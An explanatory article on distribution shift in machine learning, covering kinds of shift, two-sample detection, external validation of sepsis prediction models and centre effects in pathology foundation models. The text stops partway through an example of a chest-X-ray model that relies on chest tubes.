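# Distribution shift in machine learning: how it degrades models, how it is measured and how performance is restored

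## What is distribution shift, and what kinds are there?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model that reads chest X-rays may learn from one hospital's images and then be used at another hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. A spam filter learns from last year's mail and has to sort this year's. Each set of data comes from a probability distribution, which gives the frequency of every possible combination of values. The training data come from the source distribution, and the data in use come from the target distribution. Data from the source distribution are called in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution.

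Many researchers call the same thing dataset shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) trace that term to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues that grew out of a workshop at the 2006 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found authors who used the narrower term "covariate shift" for two opposite conditions.

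### What a test score guarantees

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixels of a scan, and predicts a label y, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Its developers usually set aside part of their labelled data as a test set and report how often the classifier errs on it. This error rate carries over to future cases if every example in training, testing and use is drawn independently from the same joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of seeing input x together with label y. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), relies on the same assumption and picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data.

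If the assumption holds, a test score is a useful estimate of the true error rate. The *Generalization in Classification* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning calculates how precise that estimate is for a fixed classifier and n fresh examples. The error rate on the test set equals the true error rate on average, and its standard deviation is at most √(0.25/n), which is 0.01 for 2,500 examples and 0.005 for 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the measured error therefore lies within 0.01 of the true one about 95% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no large-sample approximation, puts the requirement closer to 15,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as much data. The developers must also choose the classifier without consulting the test set; if they run twenty classifiers through the same test, at least one may well get a misleading score.

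This arithmetic does not apply when a classifier's cases come from a different distribution, Q(x, y). A larger test set then only gives a more precise measure of performance on the source distribution. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that medical applications often break the assumption that the two distributions match, because the patients in a study differ from those in the clinic in demographics, how they were selected and disease prevalence.

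### Covariate, label and concept shift

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is the frequency of each input and P(y) is the frequency of each label. P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input, which is what a classifier tries to learn. P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label, such as the range of scans that tumours produce.

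In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (also called covariates) changes, but the relation of label to input stays the same: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of a model that uses a person's smoking habits to predict whether they will develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk that a given habit carries.

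Storkey argues that such a change makes no difference to a model that has learned the true P(y | x), since one person's risk does not depend on how many others smoke. Real models only approximate P(y | x), so the change can hurt them. A straight line fitted to a curve follows it best where the source data are densest, and may be far off if the inputs move to another part of the curve. A more flexible model can follow the curve, but it has little to learn from in regions where it saw few examples. Even a perfect model's average accuracy can fall if the target contains more borderline cases.

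Label shift is the converse, where Q(y) ≠ P(y) but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). During a flu epidemic, for example, many more patients have flu, but flu still causes the same fever and cough. Older works call this prior probability shift.

Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels, so that Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so a translation system might need different outputs for the same sentence in different regions. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time, so the same symptoms can lead to a different diagnosis.

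A concept shift may be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which all cats are suddenly labelled "dogs" and all dogs "cats", while the images stay the same. A classifier would now be wrong on every image it used to get right, but the images alone would not reveal this. Any method that works without target labels therefore has to assume that something has stayed fixed.

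Covariate shift is usually the more plausible assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, because the cancer causes the lesion's appearance and the pathologist doesn't use the photograph. Editing a scan would change the outline a radiologist draws around a tumour, because the radiologist works from the scan.

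The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. If every input has only one possible label, a change in label frequencies leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so the shift is both a covariate shift and a label shift. If the source contains only photographs of cats and dogs and the target only cartoons, the source data give no value of P(y | x) for a cartoon, so nobody can say whether it changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift fails where source and target inputs do not overlap, and proposes a substitute that researchers can estimate from finite samples.

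### Label shift in numbers

Suppose a classifier flags patients who may have a certain disease. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is 0.90. It was developed at a hospital where the prevalence of the disease, the share of patients who have it, is 10%, and is then used at a clinic where the prevalence is 2%. If the disease looks the same in both places, this is pure label shift, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

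| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital (10%) | Clinic (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The classifier is the same, but at the clinic six out of seven alarms are wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this and even rises a little. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives accuracy as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence). When specificity is higher than sensitivity, accuracy rises as the disease gets rarer.

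Bayes' theorem gives the same figures using odds. An alarm is eight times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one (0.80 against 0.10), and this ratio is called the positive likelihood ratio. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by that ratio, from 1:9 to 8:9 at the hospital and from 1:49 to 8:49 at the clinic. Someone who knows the new prevalence can therefore correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining it.

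When a diagnostic test moves to a population with a different prevalence, P(x | y) may well change too, although medical teaching often assumes that it stays fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, advises readers to regard sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Test performance can also differ greatly between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 mm Hg, but only 3.8 in those with higher pressure.

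### Mixed shifts and their causes

In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts that change both factors at once, because they thought such shifts were rarer than the pure kinds and impossible to solve. More recent researchers expect mixed shifts. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes how they arise in medicine. Two centres may treat patients with different recorded risk factors, which is covariate shift. They may also have different standards of care, or patients with different unrecorded genomic alterations, so that two people with identical records face different outcomes, which is concept shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses the combined shift that results when a label shift and a covariate shift occur one after the other.

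*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reports an attempt to separate the kinds of shift in real data. The researchers reweighted source examples to correct for covariate shift or label shift. This recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, so they concluded that neither kind alone could explain the drops. However, they also suspected that their samples were too small for the reweighting to work, which weakens that conclusion. Better support comes from one case in which a correction involving only six features recovered all of the lost performance.

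Even domain experts may not know which shifts harmed a model's performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) takes its case studies from situations where they did not know, including predictions of health insurance coverage in different US states and a comparison of academic hospitals with safety-net hospitals, which treat patients regardless of their ability to pay.

Unlabelled data is not always enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), doing so from the data alone is impossible under the paper's assumptions. For example, the classifier flags 17.0% of patients at the hospital and 11.4% at the clinic. Suppose the alarm is the only feature recorded for each patient, and the clinic has no confirmed diagnoses yet. Two explanations then fit the clinic's 11.4% exactly. Under label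 shift, the disease is rarer at the clinic, where 2% of patients are sick and 14% of alarms are correct. Under covariate shift, fewer of the clinic's patients trigger the alarm, but those who do are as likely to be sick as at the hospital, so 47% of alarms are correct and 7.5% of patients are sick.

Knowing how the data came about can help to decide which kind of shift is present. Moreno-Torres and colleagues name biased selection and a changing environment as the most important causes of shift. Biased selection can cause covariate shift if the chance that a case enters the training data depends only on its inputs, label shift if it depends only on the label, and any kind of shift if it depends on both. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups differed in age,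 hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, so a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly without learning anything about the disease. The correlation between age and disease in that sample is spurious, meaning that age predicts the label in the source data but not reliably elsewhere. An environment can change because the seasons alter satellite images, for example, or because opponents such as spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

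### Shifted populations and odd inputs

Distribution shift is a property of a population. Each patient at the clinic with 2% prevalence may look just like some patient at the hospital, and only the proportions differ. A single odd input is another problem. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. Either answer is wrong, however ordinary all the other pictures are. (They count this as concept shift, a wider use of the term than a changed relation between the same inputs and labels.)

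The two problems need different tools. A detector of odd inputs scores each case as it arrives, so that the system can pass unusual ones to a person. It may not flag any patient at the clinic, even though the proportions have changed. Detecting that change requires comparing a sample of patients from the clinic with a sample from the hospital.

### The statistics of detection

A two-sample test makes that comparison. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that both samples come from the same distribution. The analyst computes a statistic that tends to grow with the difference between the samples, and reports a shift if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The statistic can be as simple as a difference in average age, or it can use a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two data points.

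Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference. The false alarm rate is how often it reports a difference when there is none, and analysts usually set it in advance, often at 5%. Power is how often the test detects a real difference, and it depends on the size of the shift and the amount of data. With a 5% false alarm rate, a standard comparison of the alarm frequencies at the hospital and the clinic (17.0% and 11.4%) with 100 patients from each would detect the difference only about one time in five. Reaching 80% power would take about 600 patients from each.

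The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Reporting a shift only when the p-value is 0.05 or less keeps the false alarm rate to at most 5%. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure harm, because with enough data a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value. A monitoring system that runs a fresh test every day at the 5% level will raise about 18 false alarms a year.

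A permutation test obtains the p-value by reshuffling the group labels. Suppose four patients from the source are 41, 48, 52 and 55 years old, and four from the target are 58, 63, 67 and 74. The average ages differ by 16.5 years. If both groups came from the same distribution, all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight patients "source" and the other four "target" would be equally likely. Only the actual labeling and its reverse give a difference of 16.5 years or more in either direction, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Larger samples can be split in too many ways to list, so analysts draw several hundred or a few thousand splits at random. The method works for any statistic and needs no formula for that statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis.

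Many studies of shift report performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold on a model's score. The area equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two sick patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and three healthy ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the sick patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, treating those inputs as the positive cases.

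AUROC depends only on the distribution of scores within each label, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. The alarm in the worked example, treated as a score with two values, has an AUROC of 0.85 at both the hospital and the clinic, although the share of alarms that are correct falls from 47% to 14%.

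## How much performance do models lose at a new site?

Researchers measure the loss by external validation, in which they run a finished model on data from a hospital that took no part in developing it and compare the result with the developer's figure. They usually compare AUROC, because a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect it. A lower AUROC at the new hospital therefore points to another difference, such as sicker patients, different equipment, different habits of recording data or a different definition of the disease.

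Some of the best-documented cases involve models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Many hospitals use these models to warn staff when a patient's risk is rising, because early treatment saves lives.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and has about 41% of the inpatient market. In 2018 it released a model for predicting sepsis, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model uses a form of logistic regression to compute a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites.

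In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the Michigan result with those of two later studies. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, was entirely below Epic's range.

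The pooled figure is a poor predictor of performance at any one hospital. Nine of the eleven results in it came from one hospital network, where AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of admissions) had the lowest AUROCs, and the hospital with the least (4%) had one of the highest. Label shift alone cannot produce this pattern, so the patients or their records must have differed in other ways.

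Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's figures for other models with results from elsewhere:

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model lost almost no performance on average, although its AUROC was only 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients. Some of the larger drops are partly due to differences in who was studied. For example, the end-of-life model reached 0.82 in a study of 215,731 older adults, but only 0.71 and 0.73 in two much smaller groups of cancer patients.

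### Version 2 and the problem of thresholds

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model before using it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold for each system at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

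| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among the visits analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, lower than the new version's at every site. Fine-tuning's share of the improvement is unknown because nobody tested the new model without it.

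Because thresholds vary between hospitals, one hospital cannot safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, fewer patients would have reached it, and the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold, the model would have caught more than 60% of Emory's cases, but with more false alarms. AUROC does not reveal either problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score at one hospital would not change its AUROC, but far fewer patients would reach a fixed threshold.

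A hospital also cannot work out a suitable threshold from the score's face value, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity there. It caught 82% of cases, and about a fifth of all visits reached it.

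A hospital therefore needs some of its own labelled cases to choose a threshold, and it must also check how many alerts that threshold will produce. At the same 60% sensitivity, the model wrongly flags about 160 of every 1,000 visits at Michigan and about 40 at MetroHealth.

### From the United States to Berlin

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) took a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of US intensive care stays, and tested it on BerlinICU without any local training. BerlinICU covers 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Every hour, the network estimated the risk that sepsis would begin within six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American patients it had not seen in training and 0.67 in Berlin.

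The loss would mean more false alarms at the bedside. With the threshold set to give 80% sensitivity, a patient without sepsis triggered 0.25 alarms an hour in the American data and 0.55 in the Berlin data, or roughly one every four hours compared with one every two. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut both rates by about three quarters, but the Berlin rate was still more than twice the American rate.

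Part of the 0.17 drop in AUROC depends on how Do and colleagues handled the records of patients who never developed sepsis. Their main analysis followed these patients until they left intensive care or for seven days, whichever came first. Most patients are stable shortly before discharge, so they are easy to recognise as low-risk. They also ran an analysis that ended these records earlier, at times matched to when other patients developed sepsis. This lowered the American AUROC by 0.06 and barely changed the Berlin one, so the drop shrank to 0.11.

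Moving to another country was probably not the main cause of the loss. In earlier work by the same group, models trained on MIMIC-IV lost 0.07 and 0.09 on two European datasets, but 0.10 on another American one. The network consistently beat a simple logistic regression on the American data, but in Berlin the logistic regression came close to it or did better at some prediction horizons.

Some models still perform well at a new site. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke University's health system, at a different health system. They report an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 in *Evaluating Sepsis Watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work well outside the health system that built it, but it doesn't show that Sepsis Watch is better than the network tested in Berlin. As Do and colleagues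 note, sepsis patients are easier to identify in a general hospital population than among intensive care patients, who are all critically ill.

### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Hospitals also leave traces in medical images, because their laboratories slice, stain and scan tissue samples differently. A pathology foundation model is a large neural network trained on huge numbers of these scans, usually without labels. It turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar patches should get similar embeddings. Developers can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings for a particular task, such as finding tumours. The original training rewards the network for capturing any recurring difference between images, including differences in how laboratories stain samples.

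*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten such models using 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five cancer types. A simple classifier identified a patch's medical centre from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, but its cancer type with only 69% to 83% accuracy.

To measure which kind of information dominates, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index. For each patch, they find the k patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, with k = 50. They then add up two counts over all patches and divide one by the other:

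R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

If a patch has on average 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index R is 30/40 = 0.75. A neighbour that matches in both respects counts in both totals. A value above 1 means that neighbours share a patch's cancer type more often than its centre. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74, below its predecessor's 0.84. The index is only a relative measure, and embeddings that carried no information would also score about 1 in this dataset.

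The signatures also contributed to errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that led to each mistake. If the centre had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB. They tested 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found robustness deficits in all of them. Models with a low robustness index also tended to generalise less well. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with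 healthy tissue. Centre information is most dangerous in cases like this, where one hospital supplies mostly tumours to the training data and another supplies mostly normal tissue. A classifier can then use this spurious correlation to succeed by recognising the hospital.

PathoROB uses a revised index that counts only neighbours that share either the tissue class or the centre, but not both. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those from the original index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the revised scale.

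*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports a flaw in the revised index. On Camelyon, one of the benchmark's datasets, 54% to 90% of patches had no neighbour of either kind among the fixed number examined, so the score excluded them. The excluded patches varied by model, so the index compared models on different patches.

Their alternative scores each patch by comparing its distance to the nearest patches of the same tissue class from other centres with its distance to the nearest patches of another class from the same centre. On Camelyon, the same-centre patches were closer for 9% of patches in the best-scoring model and 99% in the worst. The effect was weaker on two other datasets, but every model still had some such patches. The new measure and the old index rank the models in nearly the same order, so the index is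 still usable for a rough ranking. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* (2026) reports that further training improved the average index of every model tested, raising it by 0.048 to 0.366.

### Separating the causes

Most comparisons between sites change several things at once, which makes it impossible to say how much each contributed to a loss.

| Comparison | Patients | Equipment and recording | Outcome definition | Model |
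|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's figures and Michigan's, version 1 | Differ | Differ | May differ | Same |
| MIMIC-IV and BerlinICU | Differ | Differ | Differs | Same |
| Version 2 at four health systems | Differ | Differ | Same | Tuned separately |
| Version 2 at Mass General Brigham, three definitions | Same | Same | Differs | Same |

In Berlin, for example, 43% of the patients received drugs to raise their blood pressure, against 13% in the American data. The Berlin dataset also had no laboratory cultures, which the standard definition of sepsis uses as a sign of suspected infection. Instead, Do and colleagues had to infer it from at least three days of antibiotics. They list these and other possible causes, but cannot tell from their data how much each contributed to the loss.

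The effect of the outcome definition is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can relabel the same patients. Dutta and colleagues labeled 198,494 visits using three established definitions of sepsis. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 under the research definition it was trained on, 0.94 under one based on the rules for US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the three definitions. Changing the definition is a concept shift, since the same record can receive a different label.

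That spread of 0.09 is half the distance between the top of Epic's range for version 1 and the pooled 0.65, so the choice of sepsis definition could account for a good part of the apparent loss. Dutta and colleagues also cite a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. However, that study took place at a different hospital, so its patients may have differed too.

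The mix of patients can matter even more. Within Mass General Brigham, under the research definition, the AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole visits, it was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, very few of whom had sepsis. Including them raises the AUROC because the model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis.

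This may help to explain the results from the four health systems. The median stay was 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth, where AUROC was highest, and 0.9 and 1.25 days at Michigan and Oregon. Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 predicts sepsis that begins before a patient arrives better than sepsis that develops in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large specialist centres, which had more complex patients and more sepsis that developed in hospital.

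Recording practice matters because a patient's record also reflects what the staff think. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. Version 2 did much better, with its AUROC falling by no more than 0.03 at any site when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis.

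Laboratory routines affect version 2 in another way. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The published AUROCs therefore overstate the share of a hospital's sepsis cases that the model can help with.

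An alert can make the model look more accurate than it is by prompting a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after version 2 was introduced, which suggests this effect was small. But all four health systems had already used version 1, so the earlier rates may have contained the same bias.

The sepsis studies provide little evidence about the effect of equipment. Pathology provides better evidence, because laboratories can stain or scan the same tissue in several ways. Kömen and colleagues describe earlier work that did this and found that the embeddings changed substantially. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* reports a similar test of 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of tumours. The researchers simulated four staining conditions on a single dataset,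 so only the staining varied. A classifier's accuracy on the original images was only weakly related to how well it withstood the changes.

A model can also lose accuracy on new patients from the same hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on prostate tissue from nine patients, with one slide each. Classifiers trained on part of a slide graded other patches from that slide with 72% to 80% accuracy, but classifiers trained on eight slides graded the ninth with only 47% to 60% accuracy. All nine slides came from the same medical centre, so differences between centres cannot explain the drop. The model whose embeddings revealed the slide's identity most clearly also had the highest accuracy on new slides, which suggests that a strong signature does not always mean poor generalisation. Nine slides are too few for precise estimates, but the result shows that a test at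 a new centre needs a comparison with new patients at the old one, because researchers may otherwise attribute to the hospital a loss that would occur with any new patient.

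## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

The sepsis and pathology studies mostly measured how much performance a model loses at a new site. A hospital choosing between several models also needs to know whether the one with the highest accuracy on the developers' data will be the best on its own patients. In many experiments with images, the ranking stays almost the same on new data, even though nearly every model gets worse. If you plot each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, the points lie close to a rising straight line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

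### The rebuilt test sets

The pattern emerged when researchers rebuilt two famous test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers had been tuning their models on the same test images for almost a decade, so the published accuracies might have been too high. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 images for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they extended the experiment to ImageNet and tested a wider range of models.

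The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could. It drew the new CIFAR-10 images from the same collection as the old ones, and the new ImageNet images from Flickr uploads of about the same period. The people who checked the labels used the original instructions. The new test sets were CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images, and ImageNetV2, with 10,000. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2.

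| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

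On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new test set was roughly 1.69 times accuracy on the original test set, minus 72.7 points, so a model that scored one point higher on the original scored about 1.69 points higher on the new one. On ImageNet, the corresponding increase was 1.11 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models almost regained their original ImageNet accuracies. Chance cannot explain such large drops on test sets of this size, and years of tuning on the old test images are also an unlikely explanation. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The difference in image selection, which the team could not avoid even with the original instructions, lowered the best ImageNet model's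 accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

### From two test sets to many shifts

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks, and tested each on source and target data. Their plots use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A rise from 84% to 97.7% therefore covers the same distance on the plot as a rise from 50% to 84%. The points fit a straight line more closely on this scale than on the ordinary one.

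R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the fitted line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Source data | Target data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
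| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Longer training, different settings and more source data changed a model's source and target accuracy, but the same linear relationship between the two still held. Someone who knows that relationship for a particular shift can therefore predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Related methods estimate target accuracy from unlabelled target data.

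Miller and colleagues also showed how such a line can arise. In their simplified problem, each label is +1 or −1, and the inputs for each label form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. A linear classifier adds up the features with certain weights and predicts the sign of the total. On the probit scale, its accuracy equals the average total for a positive case divided by the standard deviation of the totals. In the target, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their spread changes by a factor γ, and their centres also move apart or together along a random direction. The first two changes multiply the classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ. The random movement adds only a term of order 1/√d, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights. This gives

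Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ stands for the conversion to the probit scale. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 97.7% source accuracy gets 91.9% on the target, and one with 84.1% gets 75.8%.

The argument requires the random direction to be independent of what the classifier has learned. A spurious correlation that does not hold in the target data breaks this independence, because the inputs then change in a direction the classifier relies on.

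### Points above the line

Suppose the line predicts 80% target accuracy for models with 90% source accuracy, and one such model reaches 85%. That model has lost less accuracy than expected, an advantage researchers call effective robustness.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from another dataset, sometimes produces this advantage. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images. These networks became more accurate on both source and target data but stayed on the ordinary line. On wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks without pretraining. ImageNet networks not trained on CIFAR-10 lay above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line, though they were still less accurate on a rebuilt test set than on the original.

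The line usually slopes upwards, which also looked like evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If a spurious correlation raises source accuracy but lowers target accuracy, the models that rely on it most should score higher on the source and lower on the target, so the line should slope downwards. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had also found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new environments.

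However, Miller and colleagues had themselves found an exception in Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and randomly altering the training images only reduced it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. In such cases, a researcher who keeps only the models with the best source scores will discard the ones that do best on the target.

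### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Accuracy on new data may also rise with accuracy on familiar data because the benchmark doesn't test whether models rely on a shortcut. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube.

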